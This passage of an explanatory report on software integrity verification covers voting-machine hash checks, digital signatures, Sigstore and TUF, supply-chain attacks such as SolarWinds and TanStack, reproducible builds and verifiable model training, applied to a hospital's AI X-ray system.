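While following these steps, Mechler forgot to put the trusted file on the second drive. The computer displayed an error because it could not find the file, then displayed the message "DS200 firmware matches Trusted Hash File." The scripts for ES&S's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

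The script used *diff*, a standard program that prints the differences between two files. Diff sends these to one output channel and error messages to another, and the ES&S script checked only the first. With no trusted file to read, diff printed no differences, so the script reported a match. Diff also returns a number when it finishes: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. Mechler wrote that the script should have used this number and checked that both files existed. An attentive official could have noticed the error on the screen, but ES&S had told officials in its instructions that the match message meant success.

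The reference values were a problem on the computers that run the election management system, which counties use to design ballots and add up results. ES&S told customers to hash these computers immediately after installation and use the results as "golden" hashes for later checks. Such a check can show that the software has changed since installation, but if the wrong version was installed at the start, it will pass every later check. *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, by Appel and Greenhalgh, describes ES&S's whole hash-checking system as if it worked this way. But Mechler's report limits the problem to the election management computers, and the scripts for the scanners and voting devices used a separate trusted file.

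Mechler also learned that ES&S employees had carried out the hash check for some customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. Appel and Greenhalgh found a sales contract under which the customer would lose its warranty unless ES&S did the acceptance testing, the checks a buyer makes on delivery. ES&S disputed Mechler's account in Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*, saying that counties had always done the hash check themselves and that its technicians made only a different comparison after installing the software. The company did not explain how that comparison worked.

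One reason to leave the check to the vendor was its difficulty. A second Texas examiner, Pinney (2020), wrote in *Election Systems & Software* that a county with little technical expertise should be able to do the check without the vendor's technicians, but that this procedure was too complicated. Douglas Jones, a former chair of Iowa's board of voting machine examiners, proposed in a comment on Appel and Greenhalgh's article that small counties share an office with expert staff. Small hospitals could share expert staff in the same way.

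Some of the checks had failed, and ES&S had not told the state. Certain machines displayed a small picture with a copyright date when they started, and some updates left the old picture in place, so the digest did not match. ES&S told counties to ignore the failure. The test laboratories later agreed that this mismatch was harmless, but state officials pointed out that a county could not tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one. An insider would also have known which file officials had learned to ignore.

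The system counted Mechler's mock election correctly, and both examiners recommended certification. The faulty check is not evidence that the machines miscounted votes, but it had passed through federal certification unnoticed. According to Zero Day, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the EAC in 2008 to set up a way to test vendors' checking tools. Four years later the EAC had no plans to do so.

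ES&S fixed most of the problems. Mechler (2022) reports in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0* that the scripts now warned users about missing files and that the election management computers used reference values from the test laboratory.

Examiners found further weaknesses in the next version. Hurley's *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System "ESS 6.3.0.0"* (2024), which includes reports by several of them, describes a check in which all the expected hashes matched. But the vendor's disc contained a set of reference hashes, which one examiner said should come only from the authorities. The checking script was also plain text, so someone could have edited it to report success every time. The examiner suggested converting the script to a form that is harder to edit, but that would also make it harder for a county to read. The examiner also suggested that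 counties get the script from the EAC or the state instead of the vendor, which seems more useful.

Five files were never expected to match. One was an installation log, which contains the date and time of installation and so differs on every computer. The others were database settings. A supplier of medical software could avoid such mismatches by leaving logs out of the manifest and doing a line-by-line comparison of any settings that vary, so that staff don't get used to ignoring failed checks.

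The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (August 2026), a training course for county officials, describes the current system, in which the vendor no longer supplies the reference hashes. The test laboratory generates them during federal certification, the EAC passes them to the state, and the state emails them to counties in encrypted form.

The course also offers a spreadsheet formula that displays "Match" if two cells are equal. Two empty cells are equal, so a county that forgot to paste in either value would again get a match. According to one slide, officials should expect 32 characters in each hash, but the example on that slide has 64.

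### When a machine reports its own digest

Appel and Greenhalgh's more basic objection is that an attacker who can change the software that counts votes may also be able to change the software that calculates hashes. The altered machine could then report the digest that the inspector expects. The hospital's server has the same weakness if staff run a hashing program on it, because an intruder who controls the operating system can give that program an unaltered copy of every file.

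The usual answer is to read the storage with a different computer. The federal voting guidelines that Appel and Greenhalgh quote say that checking should be possible without using software installed on the voting system. Hospital staff could shut down the server and connect its disk to a computer they trust, or start the server from a clean USB drive. Any malicious program on the disk would then not be running, so it could not interfere with the hashing.

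This answer works only if the trusted computer reads the storage directly. If the voting machine's own software copies itself to a USB drive for inspection, altered software could write out a clean copy. Even a direct reading of the disk misses software inside other chips, such as the disk's controller, and changes that exist only in a running machine's memory. If the hospital rents its server from a cloud provider, staff cannot remove the disk.

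Texas only partly follows the rule. In 2022 Mechler criticised ES&S because the election management computers ran the checking scripts themselves, and said that the verifying system should be independent. Under the 2026 instructions, computers running the older ES&S version must start from a separate Linux disc, but those running the newer version still start from their existing operating system. Voting devices from Hart, another manufacturer, calculate their own hashes when an official presses a button. These checks can find an honest mistake, such as an outdated version, but they offer much less protection against someone who has altered the machine on purpose.

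Appel and Greenhalgh conclude that elections should rely on hand-marked paper ballots and random audits of those ballots. Such audits can reveal a wrong count whatever software the machines ran. The nearest equivalent at the hospital is the radiologists' own reading of each X-ray. Those readings could reveal a less accurate model, but not a program that secretly copies patients' images.

### Checking only some of the machines

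Texas counties must check their equipment when they receive it. Before each election, they need to check only ten devices of each type or 5% of them, whichever is fewer. In the course's example, a county with 60 ballot-marking devices has to check three.

If one of the 60 is altered and the county picks the three at random, the chance of including it is 3/60, or 5%. If six are altered, the chance that all three picks miss them is

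(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) ≈ 0.725,

so the county finds at least one about 27.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance, it would need to check 23 devices. Above 200 devices the limit of ten applies, and the sample becomes an even smaller share of the total.

| Devices in the county | Checked | Altered | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 6 | 27.5% |
| 60 | 3 | 60 | 100% |
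| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 65% |

These figures hold only if the hash check always works and nobody can predict which devices the county will pick. An insider who knew the selection in advance could alter the other devices.

A small sample is good at finding mistakes that affect every machine, such as a technician installing the wrong version across the county, but poor at finding a single altered machine. Repeating the check improves the odds slowly. If one of the 60 machines stays altered through ten elections and the county draws a new random sample each time, the chance of finding it at least once is about 40%.

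Sampling makes sense for counties because officials have to carry USB drives from machine to machine. The hospital's servers are on a network, so a script can check all of them every night. If Knight Capital had checked one of its eight servers at random, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of finding the old program.

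## What does a signature add, and how can signing fail?

To compare digests, the hospital needs a trustworthy reference value for every release. Texas encrypts the reference hashes it emails to counties, but hashes are not secret. A county mainly needs to know that the list came from the state, which a signature can show. Once the hospital has a trustworthy copy of the laboratory's public key, it can accept signed digests for all later releases by any route, even from a server that an attacker controls.

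### How signing works

In Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the private key is in effect a huge random number *a*. The public key is *A* = *a*·*B*, where *B* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and the multiplication means adding *B* to itself *a* times by a special rule. A computer can calculate *A* from *a* in a fraction of a millisecond, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from *A* to *a*.

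To sign a manifest *M*, the supplier's program picks a fresh secret number *r* and computes

*R* = *r*·*B*, *k* = hash(*R*, *A*, *M*), *S* = *r* + *k*·*a*.

The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*), 64 bytes in all. The hospital can compute *k* itself, because it has *R*, *A* and *M*. It then checks whether

*S*·*B* = *R* + *k*·*A*.

For a genuine signature the two sides are equal, because *S*·*B* is *r*·*B* plus *k*·*a*·*B*. If someone changes one character of the manifest, *k* changes and the check fails. A forger who does not know *a* cannot find an *S* that passes the check. The hospital then hashes its files and compares the hashes with the manifest as before.

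A successful check shows only that someone with the private key signed this manifest. The supplier may have signed its trial versions and withdrawn releases with the same key.

The hospital also has to know whose key it is using. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. The hospital then has to trust the authority, and authorities make mistakes. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered several private keys of the authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone could have found keys that small by computing 1·*B*, 2·*B*, 3·*B* and so on until the result equalled the public key, and could then have issued certificates in other companies' names. According to Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put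 The Internet At Risk* (2026), the maintainers of the Go programming language released an update on 20 October that blocks eight such keys. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only the supplier's own certificate, rather than one from any authority that its operating system trusts.

### Signed statements about tests

The laboratory can sign a separate statement of the test results, which a signature on a manifest does not cover. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where the property could be a score on a particular test.

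The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for such statements. Each has a *subject*, which gives the artefact's digest, a *predicate type*, which identifies the kind of statement, and a *predicate*, which holds the content. The signature covers all three. For the hospital's X-ray model, the laboratory could sign a statement like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of the release manifest |
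| Predicate type | Validation result |
| Test report | Digest of the report |
| Test images | Digest of the list of X-rays |
| Test set-up | GPU type, driver and library versions |
| Intended use | Moving adult chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the queue, at a threshold of 0.30 |
| Approver | A named person at the laboratory |
| Expiry | Date by which the laboratory must renew the statement |

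Because the statement contains both digests, nobody can attach the report to a different release or swap in a more favorable report. If the hospital starts using the model on children, the signature will still be valid, but anyone who reads the statement can see that it does not cover them.

The supplier, the laboratory and the hospital's quality department can each sign their own statement about the same digest. If the hospital requires all three, an attacker who steals the supplier's key can sign an altered release but cannot produce the other two statements.

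A signed statement can be false. CoSAI says customers should trust a signer less after a false statement, but that is not much help to a hospital that depends on one supplier. The signature still makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

CoSAI also advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. Customers should check the signature after the download and again just before the software loads the model into memory.

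### Provenance

SLSA's provenance records use the in-toto format too. The predicate lists the source repository and exact revision, the build instructions, the dependencies and the service that ran the build. The build service signs the record, so a developer who builds a modified version on a laptop cannot easily pass it off as an official build. At SLSA's third build level, the build steps must also have no access to the signing key.

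A provenance record is useful only if somebody compares it with what it should contain. A program that checked only that signed provenance existed would have accepted the malicious KICS images.

### Sigstore

A supplier that signs with one private key for years has to protect it all that time, and a thief can use it until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free open-source service, avoids this by using each key once. Suppose the X-ray supplier builds its software on GitHub. Based on the descriptions in Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, signing a release would work like this:

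1. GitHub gives the build job an identity token, a short signed message that names the repository and the job. A person who signs by hand logs in with an email account instead.
2. The job makes a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
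3. The job signs the manifest and throws away the private key.
4. The job sends the signature, the certificate and the digest to Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. A year later, the hospital checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the signature fits the public key in it. The certificate expired long ago, so the hospital also checks the log entry or a separate signed timestamp, which shows that the job signed within the ten minutes.

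The hospital has to specify which signer's identity the checking program accepts. Anyone with an email account, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the program must reject signatures from any other identity.

Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. The log leaves a public record of the insider's signature but does not prevent the signing. The record helps only if the company regularly checks the log for entries it did not make.

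Without long-lived keys to steal, attackers have more reason to go after identities. Fulcio itself had a flaw in how it looked up identity providers' public keys. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Fulcio* (2026) rates the flaw high severity because an attacker could bypass the checks with a redirect to another server, but it lists no public exploit.

### An expired certificate that could keep signing

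On 3 December 2026 Chainguard, a software security company, disclosed a Sigstore flaw that let an attacker with one stolen identity token forge signatures indefinitely, instead of for the usual ten minutes or so.

The flaw began with an unusual public key. Elliptic curves have a point that works like zero: adding it to another point changes nothing, and multiplying it by any number gives the same point again. Sigstore accepted this point as a public key. If *A* is the zero point, then *k*·*A* is also zero, and the check *S*·*B* = *R* + *k*·*A* shrinks to

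*S*·*B* = *R*.

The message no longer affects the result, because it entered the equation only through *k*. An attacker can set *S* to 0 and *R* to the zero point, and the resulting 64-byte signature is valid for every file.

The attacker would use the stolen token to get a certificate for the zero key, then get the signature timestamped before the certificate expired. Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature, not the file. That is enough for an ordinary key, because each signature fits only one message, but the zero key's signature fits every file. The attacker could therefore attach the old timestamp to malicious software written years later, and the hospital's checking program would accept it as signed by the supplier before the certificate expired.

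A Rekor entry should be harder to reuse than a timestamp, because it includes the file's digest.

Chainguard used an AI testing tool to find the flaw and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day and published advisory GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f on 3 December. A hospital that still runs an old checking program could accept a forgery if an attacker obtained such a certificate before the fix. Hospitals therefore have to keep the checking program up to date, even if they freeze the software it checks.

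According to Chainguard, neither part of the design was broken on its own, so tools that examine one program at a time miss this kind of flaw.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and all 84 carried valid signed provenance.

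Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* notes that TanStack had followed the usual advice. All its maintainers used two-factor login, it published with short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords, and it signed provenance for every release. The attackers took over the job that publishes the packages, so they did not need a maintainer's account.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* lists three weaknesses that the attackers combined. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with some of the project's permissions. The attackers used this job to plant files in a cache of reusable files that the release job also read. When the release job next ran, it loaded the planted files, and code in them took the job's identity token from the machine's memory. The attackers then published to npm as TanStack.

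Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that the whole publication took 6 minutes and 35 seconds. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed, but the malware published the packages before the job finished. Their provenance still named the correct repository, release job and branch.

Requiring a signed test result for each package could therefore have stopped the attack, as long as a separate machine with its own identity ran the tests and signed the result. If the release job had signed its own test results, the malware could probably have forged them too.

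AutoDoc, a personal security blog, contrasts this with an attack on Axios, another JavaScript library, in which the attackers used a stolen token to upload malicious versions by hand. Axios normally publishes through an automated job that adds provenance, so the missing provenance revealed the attack. Provenance is good at exposing uploads from outside the usual process, but much weaker against an attacker who has taken over that process.

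A hospital that runs a fixed validated release would not have received the new TanStack versions automatically. Suppliers building a release at the time were at risk, because their own signatures would have covered the malware too.

### Old releases with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after the supplier replaces the software, so last year's weights would still pass a signature check. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker who controls a download server uses this to offer an old release with a known weakness.

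The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software, prevents it with four kinds of signed file:

| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each kind of file, and how many signatures each needs |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of every file on offer |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date |

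The hospital's update program fetches the timestamp file first and uses it to find the current snapshot and targets list. It records the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones. An attacker can still block new lists and keep serving the old ones, but only until the timestamp file expires, often after a day or a week.

The timestamp key has to be on an always-online server because it signs so often. A thief who steals only that key cannot add a file to the targets list. The root and targets keys can stay offline, and the root file can require, say, three of five people to sign a change.

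Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor, and GCVE's *GHSA-fcv2-xgw5-pqxf* (2026) notes that a quorum of trusted collaborators validates the TUF files. The same advisory describes a bug in Sigstore's old TUF client that could let a malicious server overwrite files on the user's computer.

Suppliers generally use TUF to keep customers on the newest version, but a hospital wants the validated one. It may have to stay on version 4 for months after the supplier releases version 5. The laboratory or regulator could solve this by publishing its own targets list, containing only the releases it currently approves. If version 5 proved faulty, the laboratory could issue a new list that pointed back to version 4. The hospital's program would accept it because TUF's rule applies to the list's version number, not the software's.

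If a server has no internet connection, the early expiry date means that someone has to carry in new lists regularly. Otherwise, the laboratory has to set a later expiry date, which gives an attacker longer to keep serving an old list.

### Signing model files

A large model may consist of dozens of files, and signing each one separately would let someone mix correctly signed files from different releases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore created a format that signs them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a signature file that contains the digests of the weights, settings, tokenizer and any other files, and one signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing does not change the model's bytes.

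The signer can use a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, a company's own certificate authority, or Sigstore. With Sigstore, a medical supplier would not have to guard a key, but the public log would show when the supplier signed something and under which identity. The specification also allows a private Sigstore server.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chip maker has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of them is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the model's 131 GB of files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that Meta trained it.

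NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature, all from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A careful customer would get the certificate once by another route and use that copy to check later models.

OpenSSF's signing program reached version 1.0 in 2025. In its announcement, Sigstore suggested building the program into Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large model-sharing sites, so that the sites could check signatures when someone uploads a model.

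Signed model files do not help a customer who only receives answers from a hosted model. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes signing the answers too. The draft describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised version and the deployment, each containing the digest of the record before it. The server would sign every answer together with the time, a serial number, and the digests of the question and the weights. A hospital could keep these signatures as evidence of which model the supplier said it had used for each report. But a dishonest supplier that holds the signing key could sign the digest of the approved weights while running cheaper ones. The draft has a field for hardware evidence, which could make that harder.

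The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

### If the algorithm weakens

Most software signatures rely on elliptic curves or on RSA, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect elliptic curves even without one. An attacker who broke either algorithm could calculate the supplier's private key from its public key and sign anything, and the supplier would have no theft to detect.

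Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which should also resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The research is not a practical attack, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had already reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, which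 was not yet in use.

Another family of signatures relies only on a hash function. In the simplest version, the signer makes two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a digest and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign, the signer reveals the first number in each pair if that bit of the digest is 0, or the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign a different digest, a forger would need numbers that are still secret.

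Such a key is safe to use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers. LMS and XMSS, two schemes that Stern lists as NSA-approved for signing software and firmware, combine many single-use keys under one public key. The signer must count the keys it has used. If a supplier restored its signing computer from a backup, the count would return to an earlier value and the computer might use a key twice. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard, needs no count but has larger signatures and takes longer to sign.

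| Scheme | What its security relies on | Approximate signature size |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA | Lattices | 2.4–4.6 KB |
| LMS | A hash function | Usually 1–3 KB |
| SLH-DSA | A hash function | 8–50 KB |

An extra 50 KB is negligible next to 140 GB of weights, but it can matter for the small chip in an infusion pump.

### Changing the algorithm in a long-lived device

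An existing release is easy to sign again if the signature is in a separate file, because the software's bytes and digest don't change and the test results tied to that digest still apply.

The device that checks the signature is harder to change because it contains a particular algorithm and public key, sometimes in memory that cannot be rewritten. NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and circuits from which a device begins its checks, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some equipment will need new hardware.

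If the manufacturer can update the checking software, it has to do so before the old algorithm fails, because the device will use that algorithm to check the update. Once attackers can forge signatures that pass the old check, they can send their own update. The manufacturer also has to validate the new checking software like any other change, even though the X-ray model is the same.

After the update, the device should refuse signatures that use only the old algorithm, since otherwise an attacker can forge one. One option is a hybrid signature, which signs the same data with both the old and the new algorithm. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies, explains that both signatures must be valid, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. Vought also calls hybrid signatures a complicated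 stopgap.

The memo tells agencies to keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file, so that administrators can change it without new software. On a medical device, that file should be part of the validated release. Otherwise an intruder could switch the device back to the weaker algorithm by editing one line.

Once attackers can forge an algorithm's signatures, a validation statement signed with it and dated 2025 proves little, because they could have written it later and forged the timestamp as well. Laboratories can avoid this by signing their old manifests and statements again while the original signatures are still trustworthy.

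An executive order of June 2026 gives US federal agencies until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to quantum-safe signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Under Vought's memo, agencies have until 2035 for the rest, but are asked to prioritize replacing systems that cannot make the change. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. These deadlines do not apply to a private hospital, but a device it buys now could still be in use in 2041.

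R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) says that organisations must set up new certificate authorities before they can issue new certificates. It also reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal certification in September, so agencies have few products to choose from.

If a device cannot change its signature algorithm, the hospital can still compare digests. This comparison does not depend on any signature, provided the hospital has the laboratory's SHA-256 reference value on paper or in its own records and can read the device's storage with another computer.

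## Can an outsider rebuild the validated artefact from its source?

Digests and signatures do not reveal an attack on the supplier's build server, because the supplier signs the altered files as usual. To detect such an attack, someone else has to build the same source on a different machine and compare the results. This works well for much ordinary software but rarely for trained weights, and it works for quantised weights only if publishers disclose more than they do now.

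### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of programs that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers first got into SolarWinds' development environment on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They later put a program called Sunspot on the build server. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the program worked.

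Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server was running MsBuild, a Microsoft tool that compiles programs. When it found a build of Orion, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. After the compiler had built the altered file into Orion, Sunspot put the original back. A failed build would have made the developers look for the cause, so Sunspot first hashed the original file and made the swap only if it was the version the attackers expected. The added code also switched off compiler warnings about itself.

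Anyone who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received them, although SecurityWeek reports that the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred. The attackers had also got into the company's code-signing systems, according to The Hacker News (2021), but they did not need to forge a signature because SolarWinds signed whatever its build server produced.

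A second build server that the attackers could not reach would have produced a program without the backdoor, and therefore with a different digest. That difference would have been a useful warning only if two untampered builds of Orion normally produced identical bytes, and most software needs extra work to build that way. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

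Outsiders could not have rebuilt Orion because its source is secret. The test laboratory could rebuild the hospital's X-ray software if the supplier gave it the source under a confidentiality agreement.

### Making builds repeatable

Much of the work on reproducible builds has taken place in Debian, a free operating system that many servers and container images use. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, names timestamps as by far the most common reason why two untampered builds of the same source differ, followed by build paths. Many tools write the current time into the files they produce, and compilers often record the source folder's name, so building in a different folder changes the output. File order matters too, because an operating system may list a folder's files in any order and a packaging tool may pack them in that order. Reproducible Builds (2026) lists some odder causes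 that a Debian developer catalogued in July, including fonts that vary with the computer's time zone and packages that contain their own build log.

Developers can remove most of these differences. They set the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH so that build tools use a fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source. They also sort the files before packing them and replace the folder's name with a standard one. To find the remaining causes, they build the software twice under deliberately different conditions. The program disorderfs shuffles the order of files, and diffoscope unpacks the two results and shows where they differ.

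A newer compiler may produce different code for good reasons, so Debian records the build environment instead of trying to make the output independent of it. For every package, its build servers write a *.buildinfo* file that lists the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and other tools. An independent rebuilder can then run rebuilderd, a program that installs those versions in a clean environment, repeats the build and compares the result bit by bit with the package Debian distributes.

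A single rebuilder could be mistaken or dishonest. Levsen, who presented the Debian service, asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. He counted five or six installations of rebuilderd for Debian and hopes that rebuilders will eventually publish their results in public logs, where anyone can compare them. If a hospital accepted only packages that three unrelated rebuilders had reproduced, an attacker would have to compromise all three as well as Debian's own build server.

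### How much software people can rebuild

In May 2026 the rebuilders reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC and server processors in forky, the next Debian release, and 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. A separate test by Reproducible Builds, which deliberately varies the build conditions, gives 95.4% for forky on PC processors.

That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that forky would no longer accept new packages that rebuilders could not reproduce, or updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. A follow-up (Debian, 2026) explains that maintainers can still ask for an exception. Administrators can install a small program that counts the unreproduced packages on their machine. In Levsen's example, it counted 60 out of 2,268. Most of the 60 probably differ for harmless reasons, but nobody has ruled out a compromised build for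 any of them.

AI software relies heavily on Python packages, which are much harder to rebuild. In a study that Reproducible Builds summarises, Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases and two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences they consider harmless. Among rebuilds that had started from the same source, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's. Passing this check is weaker evidence than identical bytes, because an attacker could look for a harmful change that the program's rules ignore.

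Rebuilding is difficult partly because records are missing. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) points out that Python packages do not record which source code they came from, and that listing the build tools is optional. Rebuilders often have to guess the source from version tags. Yan Li and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds also describes, found that this method failed for about 15% of 2,984 popular packages. Cannon suggests that companies already rebuilding packages for their own use could help others by reporting their successes to PyPI, the main Python registry.

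Builds also become harder to repeat with age. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had reproduced when it published them. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the total could still be reproduced. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A supplier whose device will be in use for fifteen years should therefore archive every library and build tool along with the source, and the laboratory should rebuild the software at the time of approval.

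### A compromised compiler

If every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same compromised program. Ken Thompson explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how such a compiler could escape notice.

Thompson changed the source of a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he made another change: whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it added both changes to the copy. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source. The source of the compiler and of the login program was then clean, but every new compiler built with the old one still contained both changes.

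David Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses an unrelated compiler as a check. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and the unrelated compiler *T*. Suppose that *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with *A* itself. The tester compiles twice:

1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *X*, has different bytes from *A*, because *T* translates programs in its own way. But *X* should behave as *s* specifies.
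2. Compile *s* again, this time with *X*. Call the result *Y*.

If *A* does only what *s* specifies, *A* and *X* follow the same instructions, so they should translate *s* into the same bytes, and *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* has Thompson's trap, it contains code that is not in *s*, and *Y* will differ.

The test assumes that *T* does not contain the same trap. *T* may be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it translates *s* correctly. The compiler must also give the same output every time, and the computer that runs the test must not interfere with it. In a 2009 doctoral thesis, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used free compiler, with Intel's compiler as *T*, and got an exact match. A mismatch can occur without a trap. Wheeler's earlier test of a small C compiler initially failed partly because of unused bytes in how the compiler stored certain numbers.

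A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The laboratory must also have it. NVIDIA does not publish all the source code of its GPU compiler, so an outsider could not fully check the part of the X-ray software that runs on the GPU.

### Repeating the training

A model's weights come from training code and data, much as a program comes from its source. The laboratory could in principle train the X-ray model again and compare digests, but the weights would almost certainly differ.

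At each training step, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on a batch of images. It adds up these results, often from several GPUs, and adjusts the weights. The GPUs may finish in a different order each time, so the sum rounds differently and two training runs produce different weights. The software also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the images. Engineers can fix those numbers and force the GPUs to add in a set order, which can give identical weights on identical machines with identical software. This usually slows training, and a different type of GPU can still change the result.

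Researchers have tried several ways to check how a supplier trained a model, which, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, a digest cannot show.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had the trainer save the weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An auditor repeats some of these stretches of training and accepts small differences in the results. Other researchers later found ways to exploit this tolerance and forge convincing records.

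*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports exact matches between training runs on different types of GPU. The trainer calculates with extra precision and rounds the intermediate results to fewer digits, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. If a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. The method worked for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The auditor has to repeat the entire training with slower arithmetic, and both sides have to handle a large log of rounding choices.

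A cryptographic proof can spare the auditor that work and keep the training data secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one that took 130 milliseconds to check. Producing it took 15 minutes per training step, for a model with 10 million weights that processed 16 images in each step. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 X-rays would take about 65 days, and training usually needs many passes.

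Each of the hospital's X-ray weight files is 30 MB, or about 7.5 million weights at four bytes each. Exactly repeating the training that produced them looks feasible if the laboratory is allowed to see the patients' images. But the language model that drafts the reports has 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as the largest model Srivastava and colleagues tested.

### Rebuilding a quantised model

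Quantisation should be easier to repeat than training, because it is a single conversion of finished weights. Quantisation also matters in practice because the hospital might want a 4-bit version of its language model, which would take up roughly 40 GB instead of 140 GB. If the supplier had published only the original weights, the hospital might get the smaller version from somebody else.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether outsiders could repeat such conversions. They studied GGUF files, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, and llama.cpp, the main free program for making and running them. They describe the conversion as

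*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *Q* is the converted file and *T* now stands for the conversion, not for Wheeler's compiler. The other letters are its inputs:

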